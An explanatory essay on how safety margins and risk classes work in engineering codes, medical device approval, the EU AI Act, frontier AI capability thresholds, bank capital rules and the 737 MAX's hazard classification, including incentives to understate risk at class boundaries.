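Reliability engineers who share Freudenthal's view in *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* would reply that a factor still depends on judgements of probability but leaves them unstated. A committee that chooses a factor of 2 instead of 3 must believe that the additional failures are rare enough to accept. If it applies the same factor to steel and timber, it also accepts very different failure rates, perhaps without noticing. With a calculation, these beliefs are at least written down, so others can dispute them.

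This reply also applies to the unsinkable ship. Vrouwenvelder holds that an analysis based on degrees of belief should in principle be able to include every uncertainty, even the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose the calculated chance of sinking is one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the analysis is badly mistaken, in which case the ship has a one in 100 chance of sinking. The total chance is then about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times higher. The cost per life saved falls from a billion dollars to about $100,000, and the analyst would now fit the lifeboats too.

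The answer depends almost entirely on two guesses, so Hansson's objection still has some merit. Another analyst could guess differently and leave the lifeboats out. But an engineer who fits them without a calculation is also guessing. Few engineers would demand a second set of lifeboats in case the first failed, so they too have to decide when to stop adding protection.

Clausen and Cantwell concede that safety factors contain judgements about both probabilities and values. For example, drivers stay three seconds behind the car ahead rather than two because reaction times vary widely, and rather than four because three seems safe enough. Clausen and Cantwell defend such rules as methods for making decisions, which can be useful even if the ideal decision is the one with the best expected outcome.

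Some of the information hidden in a safety factor comes from experience. Teichgräber recounts that the British safety factor for reinforcing steel was 2.0 in the early 20th century. In 1939, when steel was scarce, the British Standards Institution lowered it to 1.6 for members in bending and 1.8 for those in direct tension. After the war, engineers considered the lower values reasonable and settled on 1.7 for both. They had no calculated probabilities, but their experience came from buildings with actual mistakes and workmanship, which calculations usually leave out. It was still weak evidence, because engineers can't tell a very low failure rate from one ten times higher after only a few years without many collapses.

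Modern code writers preserve some of this experience when they calibrate new factors to existing practice. They can still go wrong if they reduce a factor that looks too large but compensated for something the calculation omits, such as poor workmanship in one trade.

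## How does regulation by risk class work, and what happens at the class boundaries?

Regulators who can't calculate a margin for every product, and don't want one margin for all of them, usually sort products into a few risk classes. They assign each product a class based on how bad a failure would be, and sometimes on how likely it is or how many people it would reach. The product then has to meet that class's requirements. Building codes use consequence classes, and regulators of industrial controls, medical devices and AI have similar schemes. Problems tend to arise at the boundaries between classes.

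### Turning a scale into steps

Stakes vary continuously, but requirements change only at class boundaries. Suppose one class covers possible losses from 1 million to 10 million euros. A product that could cause a loss of 1.1 million euros then faces the same requirements as one that could cause a loss of 9.9 million, nine times as much. But products with possible losses of 0.99 million and 1.01 million face different requirements, although their stakes are almost identical.

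The formula for the cost-optimal margin gives an idea of how much the unequal treatment within a class costs. Assume a thin tail, and let the regulator set the margin for a certain loss. If a product's actual loss is r times as large, its expected total cost exceeds the best achievable one by

c·s·(r − 1 − ln r)

where c is again the cost of a unit of margin and s the spread of the hazard. Take a class that covers a tenfold range of losses, with a margin that suits the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. The extra cost is then about 1.0·c·s at the top of the class and 0.5·c·s at the bottom. For the South Holland dikes, c·s was the price of 33 centimetres of dike, so this is a fairly small waste. In a class that covers a hundredfold range, the extra cost rises to 6.7·c·s at the top and 1.4·c·s at the bottom. A few classes can therefore capture most of the benefit of individual margins,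 provided none is too wide. Because too little margin costs more than too much, the regulator should also aim somewhat above the middle.

Risk classes are predictable and easy to administer. A manufacturer can look up the requirements before designing anything, and an inspector can check that they are met without repeating a risk calculation.

The jump in requirements at a class boundary also gives manufacturers near it a stronger incentive to understate the stakes, because a slight understatement can remove a whole set of duties. If the required margin rose smoothly with the stakes, the same understatement would save them only a little.

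### Integrity levels for safety controls

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic systems that keep machinery and plants safe, such as a sensor and valve that stop the flow when a tank is too full. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of failure probabilities. The band limits the chance of failing when needed for systems that rarely have to act, and the hourly rate of dangerous failures for systems that act often or continuously.

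| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Suppose that the normal controls of a petrol tank fail once in 10 years and let it overfill. The operator misses the alarm one time in 10, and the spilled petrol ignites with somebody nearby one time in five. Without further protection, the yearly frequency of a fatal fire is

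0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002

or once in 500 years. If the company accepts at most one such fire in 100,000 years, an automatic shut-off may fail at most 0.00001/0.002 = 0.005 of the time, or once in 200 demands. That puts it in SIL 2. If the fire could kill ten people and the company therefore sets a limit ten times stricter, the shut-off may fail only once in 2,000 demands, which is SIL 3.

The level is less precise than the calculation behind it. A shut-off that fails once in 110 demands is also SIL 2, but it would allow a fatal fire about once in 55,000 years, nearly twice as often as the company accepts. Engineers should therefore specify the calculated figure as well as the level.

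The class boundary is just as awkward, because a small change in an estimate can change the requirement. If the engineer puts the chance of ignition with somebody nearby at 11 percent instead of 20, the shut-off still has to meet SIL 2, but at 9 percent it only has to meet SIL 1. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within two percentage points, and an engineer who wants a cheaper shut-off has a reason to choose the lower estimate.

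Failure probabilities are also a poor guide to software faults, which don't occur at random as failures from wear do. The standard therefore also sets working methods for each level, with stricter design and testing techniques at higher levels. At SIL 4, the assessors should come from an independent organisation.

### Medical devices and approval by likeness

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has three classes of medical device.

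| Class | Examples | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| I | Elastic bandages | Registration, proper labelling and good manufacturing practice, mostly with no review before sale |
| II | Powered wheelchairs, pregnancy tests | The same, plus special controls such as performance standards, and usually clearance before sale |
| III | Pacemakers, replacement heart valves | Approval before sale, with evidence that the device itself is safe and effective |

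To get clearance through the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer has to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Approval usually requires clinical trials. The US Supreme Court noted in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours reviewing a clearance and 1,200 hours reviewing an approval. The figures are old, but a sixtyfold difference gives manufacturers a strong reason to look for an earlier device that resembles theirs.

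A device with no earlier equivalent starts in Class III, however harmless it seems, and stays there unless the FDA reclassifies it. A device's class therefore reflects both how much harm it could do and how little regulators know about it.

Small differences can also add up across a series of devices, each judged equivalent to the one before. If each of ten successive devices failed 10 percent more often than its predecessor, the last would fail 2.6 times as often as the original. DePuy's metal-on-metal ASR hip reached the US market through clearance, without clinical trials. The company recalled it in 2010 after many patients had needed a second operation.

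Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered potentially life-threatening. About 71 percent involved devices that had gone through clearance, 19 percent involved devices with full approval, and 7 percent involved devices exempt from review. Many devices capable of killing people were therefore never in the class with the strictest review. The figures don't prove that clearance makes a device more dangerous, since the FDA clears far more devices than it approves. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the Institute of Medicine concluded that similarity to an earlier device can't establish safety and recommended replacing clearance, but the FDA kept it.

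### The categories of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by use. It prohibits a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems must meet detailed requirements, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Chatbots and image generators must meet lighter transparency requirements, such as marking generated images as artificial. The Act leaves most other systems unregulated.

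The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two reasons a system can be high-risk. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside assessment before sale. Or it may serve one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education or credit assessment.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that detects someone in a lift doorway would presumably count, unlike software that only shortens waiting times.

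The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Sorting systems into a class had proved easier than working out what the class required. The amendment added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Commission announced the start of that ban in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

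| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of output by generators already on sale before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| New ban on sexual imagery | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028, previously 2 August 2027 |

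The dates when requirements take effect also create boundaries. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it may keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Two identical systems can therefore be subject to different requirements because one went on sale a week earlier. The provider of the older system also has a reason not to improve it, since a significant design change would make it subject to all the requirements.

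### When is a hiring tool high-risk?

A system for a use listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act is exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm. It has to meet one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves something a person has already done, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares for an assessment. A system that profiles people cannot use this exemption.

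The European Commission's *Employment* applies these rules to dozens of examples, some of them very close together.

| System | Classification |
|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for a recruiter, who can overrule it | High-risk |
| Organises CVs into a database that recruiters can search | Listed use, but exempt |
| Checks a professional licence against an official register | Listed use, but exempt |
| Ranks vacancies for a jobseeker who is using it privately | Outside the listed use |
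| Ranks vacancies for an employment agency, which passes them to jobseekers | High-risk |

The classification depends on whether the system influences who gets the job, which is a reasonable approximation of the stakes. But influence comes in degrees. A searchable database also affects which applicants a recruiter sees, particularly if it misreads some CVs, and adding a "best match" sorting button would probably make it high-risk. The Commission's example is slightly inconsistent about the exemption, because it describes the database as a narrow procedural task but cites the clause on preparatory tasks.

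It is hard to say how many systems lie this close to a boundary. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the German organisation appliedAI tried to classify 106 business systems under a draft of the Act. It judged 18 percent to be high-risk and 42 percent low-risk, and could not classify the other 40 percent, so the true share of high-risk systems in the sample could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent. The final text and the Commission's examples have probably resolved some of these cases since.

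### A boundary in computing power

General-purpose models don't fit a scheme based on use, because the same model can write a poem or screen a job applicant. The Act sets separate duties for them, with an upper class for models that pose "systemic risk". Under Article 51 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), a model is presumed to belong to that class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The Commission can also designate models itself (guidelines reproduced in PPC Land, 2025).

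Training compute is a convenient measure because developers know it roughly in advance and it leaves little room for argument, but it is a poor measure of danger. Better training methods produce the same abilities with less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually misses some capable models. As hardware gets cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models also exceed the threshold.

Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it despite requests from experts and governments. The Commission listed a review among its priorities for the year (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, but every update makes the rules less predictable for developers.

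Another boundary determines when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission generally presumes that it does if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Because the threshold is proportional, larger models can be modified more before the presumption applies. A company could add 3 × 10²⁵ operations to a model trained with 10²⁶ without triggering it, although that is three times the compute that would put a model trained from scratch in the systemic-risk class. The Commission can still decide such cases individually.

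Class membership has had financial consequences since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros.

### Capability thresholds instead of failure targets

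Developers of the most capable models also publish their own risk classes in safety frameworks. The boundaries are capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts these thresholds with the numerical targets of older industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable.

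A failure target combines the severity of the harm with its probability. A capability threshold only indicates that harm is possible, and the risk also depends on who can use the model and what defences they would face. Ziosi and colleagues argue that companies find it hard to justify a particular safeguard because the threshold isn't tied to any specific accident. Aviation regulators have an easier task because they have decades of data on parts that fail at fairly stable rates.

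The thresholds are also hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) set out the three main companies' thresholds in July 2026. The table paraphrases the lower threshold in each area.

| Framework | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | None | Significantly helps people with basic technical knowledge to make and use such weapons |
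| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Helps enough with major attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful weaknesses | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats |

Google DeepMind defines its thresholds by expected harm and OpenAI defines its thresholds by abilities, so the same model could cross one company's threshold and not the other's. Anthropic once planned a threshold for cyberattacks but dropped the category in February 2026.

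Two models from April 2026 show the effect of such differences. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI put the model in its "High" class, added safeguards and restricted some access. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but this triggered nothing in Anthropic's framework because the framework had no threshold that applied. A company can take precautions without a formal threshold, but outsiders then have no commitment to check them against.

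Even a written threshold may be too vague to apply. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" in biology without definitive evidence that it belonged there. Placing doubtful cases in the stricter class, much as the FDA does with new devices, is a sensible way to handle uncertainty at a boundary, but it depends on the company being willing to admit doubt.

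*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, many taken from aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent and the highest was 34 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its framework used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so some of the weakness was avoidable. The scores measure the companies' written commitments, not what they do in practice.

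### A common floor for cyber capabilities

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that would apply to every company. For cyberattacks, a model would reach the lowest threshold if it completed the simulated network attack even once within a fixed computing budget and number of attempts. Stricter thresholds would cover finding new weaknesses and attacking well-defended targets. With several thresholds, requirements can increase by a smaller amount at each one.

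The proposal would have put GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in the same class. A single lucky attempt is enough to cross the proposal's lowest boundary, although the rule was meant to prevent this. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with the standard method the proposal uses, that happens whenever there is at least one success.

A model can also stay below a threshold by chance. If it succeeds 10 percent of the time, it has a 35 percent chance of failing all ten attempts. With 30 attempts, the chance of failing them all falls to 4 percent. A larger computing budget also raises the success rate, with no sign of levelling off in the tests so far, so a model that fails at the chosen budget might succeed for an attacker who uses more computing power. For similar reasons, Stelling and colleagues recommend building a safety margin into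 thresholds, so that safeguards start before a model reaches the dangerous level.

Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm from a model's capabilities by multiplying the number of attacks a year by the chance of success and the damage per success. They estimate that unrestricted paid access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about 68 billion dollars of harm a year. Keeping the harm below 1 billion dollars, a reference point taken from California law, would mean cutting exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under unrestricted access. These figures are illustrative. They scale with an estimate of worldwide cybercrime losses that could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1 trillion dollars, and they ignore the help that AI gives defenders. Even with the low estimate of losses, the harm from unrestricted access would be far above the reference point, so that conclusion is more reliable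 than the exact percentage.

They found too little evidence to set a numerical floor for biological weapons. No one could enforce the cyber floor yet, because California's law, SB-53, penalises a developer for breaking its own framework but not for leaving a threshold out of it.

### Can regulators repair the boundaries?

Critics of fixed classes worry most about misclassified products. Ziosi and colleagues warn that poorly drawn categories can lead people to overlook risks in a system labelled low-risk, and that companies may exploit definitions to avoid duties. General-purpose systems make both problems worse because they have no single use.

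The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) answer part of this criticism. The provider's intended purpose determines the class, but excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. A system presented as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) notes that adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself lower the class. Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* says a provider can't avoid the high-risk class by splitting a high-risk task among several linked agents.

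These rules make relabelling harder, but providers still make the first assessment themselves, and the guidelines aren't binding. The Commission planned to adopt a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026). The Commission also has to review the list of high-risk uses every year and can add to it. Regular revision keeps the classes closer to the actual risks but makes them less stable, which builders complained about when US earthquake categories kept changing.

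Under another class scheme, many AI developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline, which may be their own previous model or a competitor's. The scheme's main weakness is gradual drift, because if the baseline rises with each release, every model can pass while the total risk keeps growing. A chain of medical devices, each judged equivalent to the one before, can drift away from the original in the same way. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new one to be at least as safe overall. A fixed limit on total risk would prevent the drift, though it requires an estimate of that total.

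Regulators can also make the jump in duties at a boundary smaller. In the wide zone between the two British nuclear limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so a plant just below the upper limit still has substantial duties. The AI Act has a weaker version of this: providers that use the high-risk exemption must document why it applies and enter the system in a public EU database. The Digital Omnibus kept both duties but simplified the registration form. The burden on providers is small, and the database gives inspectors a list of the systems that providers have placed just outside the high-risk class.

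## Do risk-sensitive rules still work when the regulated party measures the risk?

Many providers of AI systems are the first to assess their own products. Large banks likewise assess their own loans, and under some rules these assessments determine the bank's required safety margin. Since 1988, bank regulators have tried uniform margins, local margins and mixtures of the two. Enough banks failed in the financial crisis that began in 2007 to compare these approaches.

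### Capital as a safety margin

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders instead of depositors and other lenders. If a bank owns loans worth 100 million euros and owes 92 million, it can lose 8 million before its debts exceed its assets. Those 8 million are its margin, and a capital requirement sets the minimum. Regulators measure the margin in two ways:

leverage ratio = capital / total assets

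risk-weighted ratio = capital / Σ (risk weight × asset)

A minimum leverage ratio is a uniform margin, since a bank must hold the same capital against every euro of assets, whether it has lent that euro to the German government or to a nightclub. Risk weights vary the margin by type of asset, or even by loan.

The first international agreement on bank capital, Basel I (1988), had only five risk weights, from 0 to 100 percent. With a minimum capital ratio of 8 percent, a bank needed 8 euros of capital for a 100-euro loan to a company, 4 euros for a typical mortgage of the same amount, and none for the same amount of a rich country's government bonds. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) notes that a banker could work out the ratio with pad and pen.

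But the weights were crude. Loans to a solid company and a struggling one both had a weight of 100 percent, so a bank could lend to the struggling one at a higher interest rate without holding more capital. In 1996 regulators began to let banks use their own models for trading risks, and Basel II (2004) extended this to loans. Regulators wanted banks to measure risk better, so they offered lower capital requirements to banks that adopted models.

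### What the bank's estimate does to the margin

Under Basel II's model-based approach, the bank estimates d, the probability that a borrower will default within a year. A formula converts d into D, the share of such loans that would default in a year so bad that only one in 1,000 is worse:

D = Φ((Φ⁻¹(d) + 3.09·√ρ) / √(1 − ρ))

Here ρ measures how strongly borrowers tend to get into trouble together, and regulators prescribe it. 3.09 is the reliability index β for a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, so the formula contains a target reliability, much as a building code does. The required capital is D − d, the defaults beyond those expected in an average year, multiplied by the share of a loan that the bank loses in a default and adjusted for the length of the loan.

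Suppose a company's true default probability is 1 percent. Under Basel II's standard assumptions of a 45 percent loss on default and a 2.5-year loan, the bank needs 7.4 euros of capital per 100 euros lent. If the bank reports a probability of 0.5 percent, it needs 5.6 euros. Understating the probability by half a percentage point cuts the required capital by about a quarter, although the loan is just as risky.

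A large bank needs thousands of such estimates. Haldane and Madouros estimate that calculating its capital ratio takes several million calculations, compared with fewer than ten a generation earlier. A typical model of loan risk relied on 20 to 30 years of data, barely one crisis cycle.

After the crisis, regulators added uniform limits. Basel III (2010) introduced a minimum leverage ratio of 3 percent. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes these agreements, added an output floor, which PillarIQ's *Basel 3.1* gives as 72.5 percent. If a bank's assets total 100 million euros under the regulators' standard weights and 50 million under its own models, it must calculate its capital ratio as if its assets totalled 72.5 million.

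### Which ratio predicted failure?

Haldane and Madouros, then at the Bank of England, compared banks' ratios before the crisis with whether the banks later failed. They started with about 100 banks with assets above $100 billion, and counted a bank as failed if it was wound up or needed government intervention. They then repeated the comparison for banks with US deposit insurance, most of them small and regional.

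| Sample | Banks | Failures | Risk-weighted ratio | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large international banks | About 100 | 37 | No significant relation to failure | Significant at the 1 percent level |
| US insured banks | About 8,500 | 442 | Significant at the 1 percent level | Not significant, even at the 10 percent level |

Among the large banks, those that failed had entered the crisis with leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors', but their risk-weighted ratios were not significantly different. The more elaborate risk-weighted measure therefore did worse on the complicated banks regulators had designed it for, although it did better on the simple ones.

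Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations for the reversal. US banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, so some may have met it while buying riskier assets, which would show up only in the risk-weighted ratio. Alternatively, risk weights may work better where risks are easier to estimate.

To explore the second explanation, they tried to predict US bank failures from five indicators that supervisors commonly use: capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. They fitted the model to a random sample of banks, tested it on 4,279 others, and repeated this 10,000 times. With samples of 100 banks, the five-indicator model predicted worse than any single indicator, and even worse than a constant that gives every bank the same probability of failure. With 1,000 banks, it predicted better than the constant but still worse than liquidity alone.

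The number of failures probably explains much of this. About 5 percent of the banks failed, so a sample of 100 has roughly five failures for estimating the effects of five indicators, while a sample of 1,000 has about 50. The experiment shows the danger of estimating too many effects from too few failures, but it doesn't rule out the first explanation, because it doesn't test whether US banks had worked around their leverage ratio.

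A simulation by Haldane and Madouros also shows how many years of data a complex model can need. They generated artificial asset prices from a known statistical process and fitted models of varying complexity to them. With less than about two years of daily prices, a simple model predicted better than one whose form exactly matched the process. The matching model began to outperform a much simpler one only with more than about 400 years of data, and its advantage became substantial only at about 1,000 years. Real markets are harder to predict than these artificial prices because the process that generates real prices can change.

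### Objections to the comparison

The 37 failures came from a single crisis, so they are not 37 independent tests. Many large banks had lost money on the same kinds of mortgage securities, which carried low risk weights because their credit ratings were excellent. A defender of risk weights could reasonably conclude that regulators should keep the system and raise the weights on those securities, but the next crisis may start in another asset whose weight is too low, and nobody knows which.

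A more serious objection, which Haldane and Madouros raise themselves, is that the leverage ratio may have predicted failure well because few regulators used it. Outside North America, most large banks had no minimum leverage ratio before the crisis, so they had little reason to distort it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less informative once people have an incentive to manage it. The Basel Committee also warned, in its 2013 discussion paper *The regulatory framework: balancing risk sensitivity, simplicity and comparability*, that a rule that ignores risk can encourage banks to take more risk.

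A bank whose assets have an average risk weight of 20 percent needs capital equal to 1.6 percent of its assets under the 8 percent rule, but 3 percent under the leverage ratio. This gives it an incentive to swap safe assets for riskier ones, because it needs no extra capital until the average risk weight exceeds 37.5 percent.

Banks do seem to respond this way. *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage* (Choi, Holcomb and Morgan, 2018) studied a stricter leverage rule for the largest US banks. These banks moved into riskier, higher-yielding securities than comparable banks did, starting almost as soon as regulators finalised the rule in 2014, but the study found no sign that they became riskier overall. *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability* (Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang, 2017) similarly found that, among European banks, a leverage requirement leads to somewhat more risk-taking,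 but the extra capital more than makes up for it.

A uniform leverage ratio has fewer numbers to manipulate than an internal model, but it still depends on an honest count of assets. The examiner in the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, found that the bank had temporarily moved about 50 billion dollars off its balance sheet at the end of a quarter in 2008 to make its leverage look lower.

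Choosing a uniform rule still leaves open how large the margin should be. Haldane and Madouros calculated that, for the world's largest banks, a leverage ratio of about 4 percent would have best balanced missed failures against false alarms. Guarding against failure in that crisis would have taken a ratio of more than 7 percent. Both figures are above Basel III's 3 percent.

### Honest errors and convenient ones

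Banks' internal models can be wrong without anyone cheating. A model fitted to a decade of growth will predict too few defaults in a recession. Honest errors should cost the bank money about as often as they save it money, whereas strategic under-reporting should be greatest where the bank gains most from it.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used this difference to study loans by German banks. After Germany introduced Basel II in 2007, banks could choose between their own models and the traditional approach, and those that chose models moved their loans over in stages. So within the same economy, only some loans had a capital requirement that depended on the bank's estimate.

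The banks' models predicted too few defaults. In an earlier version of the study, Behn and colleagues estimated the gap between predicted and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Under the Basel II formula, a bank that reports a 1 percent default probability for a company loan when the true probability is 2 percent holds about 20 percent too little capital for that loan.

The gap alone could be an honest error, since the crisis came soon after the models did. Other findings are harder to explain that way. Loans under the model-based approach had higher default rates and losses than loans under the traditional one, yet significantly lower risk weights. A recession should have hurt both groups. The early summary of *The limits of model-based regulation* also reports higher interest rates on the model-based loans, which suggests that the banks knew about the extra risk and charged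 for it. Behn and colleagues also found more under-reporting at banks that had more to gain from it.

None of this proves that anybody entered a false number, because a bank can also understate its risk by trying several defensible models and keeping the one with the lowest capital requirement. If five models are unbiased and have independent errors of the same typical size, the lowest of their estimates will on average be more than one standard deviation too low. Depositors lose the same protection whether the bank chose the model to lower its requirement or convinced itself that the model was right.

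*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared the risk estimates of banks that had lent to the same borrower through a shared loan. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk, with gaps of up to a percentage point in the average default probability of a portfolio. This is probably the cleanest evidence of strategic reporting, because differences between borrowers can't explain differences between the banks' estimates.

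The rule also affected which banks did the lending. In Germany, capital requirements fell for the large banks that adopted models, and Behn and colleagues found that these banks expanded at the expense of smaller ones that kept the traditional approach. The large banks' measured risk had fallen, but their loans were defaulting more often.

### Taking the measurement back

By 2026 regulators were limiting banks' control over their own risk weights, though not to the same degree everywhere.

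The United States has gone furthest. The largest US banks have had to calculate their capital requirement twice, once with standard weights and once with their own models, and meet the stricter result. *Regulatory Capital* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, describes a joint proposal of March 2026 that would leave a single calculation and remove internal models for loans. Schroeder (2026), in *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*, reported on 1 December that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected the Fed to approve the rules that month.

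Under the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), the standard risk weights would still vary with the size of a mortgage relative to the home's value, a consumer's repayment history and a company's creditworthiness. An examiner can check the first two against documents. Assessing a company's creditworthiness still requires judgement, probably the bank's own, since US law has removed credit-rating agencies' grades from the capital rules.

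Banks could also keep using models for trading risks. Bowman (2026), in *Capital Rules for the Real Economy*, said the proposal extends their use to areas where the data are "sufficiently robust". Traded assets have new prices every day, while a given company may default once or never. But Haldane and Madouros noted that a market-risk model might use less than five years of data, and a thousand calm trading days provide little evidence of how prices would move in a panic.

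The US proposal would also change how regulators set the extra capital that the largest banks must hold because their failure would damage the whole financial system. Some banks had been adjusting their balance sheets at the end of the year, when regulators measured them. Regulators would use daily or monthly averages for some of the indicators that determine the requirement. They would also set the requirement in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, so that banks gain less by staying just below a boundary.

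In *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026), the Federal Reserve expects total capital in the banking system to fall modestly, so these changes aren't a general tightening. The leverage ratio, which Haldane and Madouros wanted to make the main rule for the largest banks, returns to being a backstop.

Britain is keeping internal models for loans but restricting them. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026) cites a "worrying degree of variability" in risk weights as one reason for the new rules. From 1 January 2027, banks will still be able to apply to the regulator for permission to use models, but the output floor will limit how much capital they can save. PillarIQ reports that the floor will reach its full level in 2030. Banks will also lose permission to model property loans that they expect to be repaid from rent, and will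 have to use standard weights or a set of prescribed categories.

The EU has applied all of Basel III except the rules for trading risks since January 2025. In June 2026 the European Commission adopted three years of relief from the effect of those rules, starting in 2027 unless the European Parliament or the Council objected. Its *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* justified the relief by delays in other countries, not by doubts about the measurements. A month later, the Commission's *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026) called parts of the EU's banking framework unduly complex and acknowledged that simplifying it would affect some capital requirements.

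### The hazard class of the 737 MAX's software

Banks have an unusually clear incentive to underestimate risk, because a lower estimate directly reduces the capital they must hold. Aircraft makers also classify risks that affect their own costs. For each way a system can fail, the manufacturer judges how severe the effect would be, and that classification determines how rare the failure must be.

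| Class | Highest acceptable rate per flight-hour | Example of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Major | About 1 in 100,000 | Much more work for the crew |
| Hazardous | About 1 in 10 million | Serious or fatal injury to a few people |
| Catastrophic | About 1 in a billion, and no single failure may cause it | Loss of the aircraft |

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. False readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

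Boeing's engineers had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the reasoning behind that rating in its report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and counteract it with controls they already knew. Its simulator tests moved the tail surface as MCAS would, but did not reproduce a faulty sensor. The test pilots therefore never faced the warnings that a false reading sets off, such as a shaking control column and speed and altitude displays that disagree.

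After the early assessment, Boeing also increased the maximum tail surface movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash that the simulator tests behind the classification had never covered the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing had also reasoned that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because the pilots would correct each in turn. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times.

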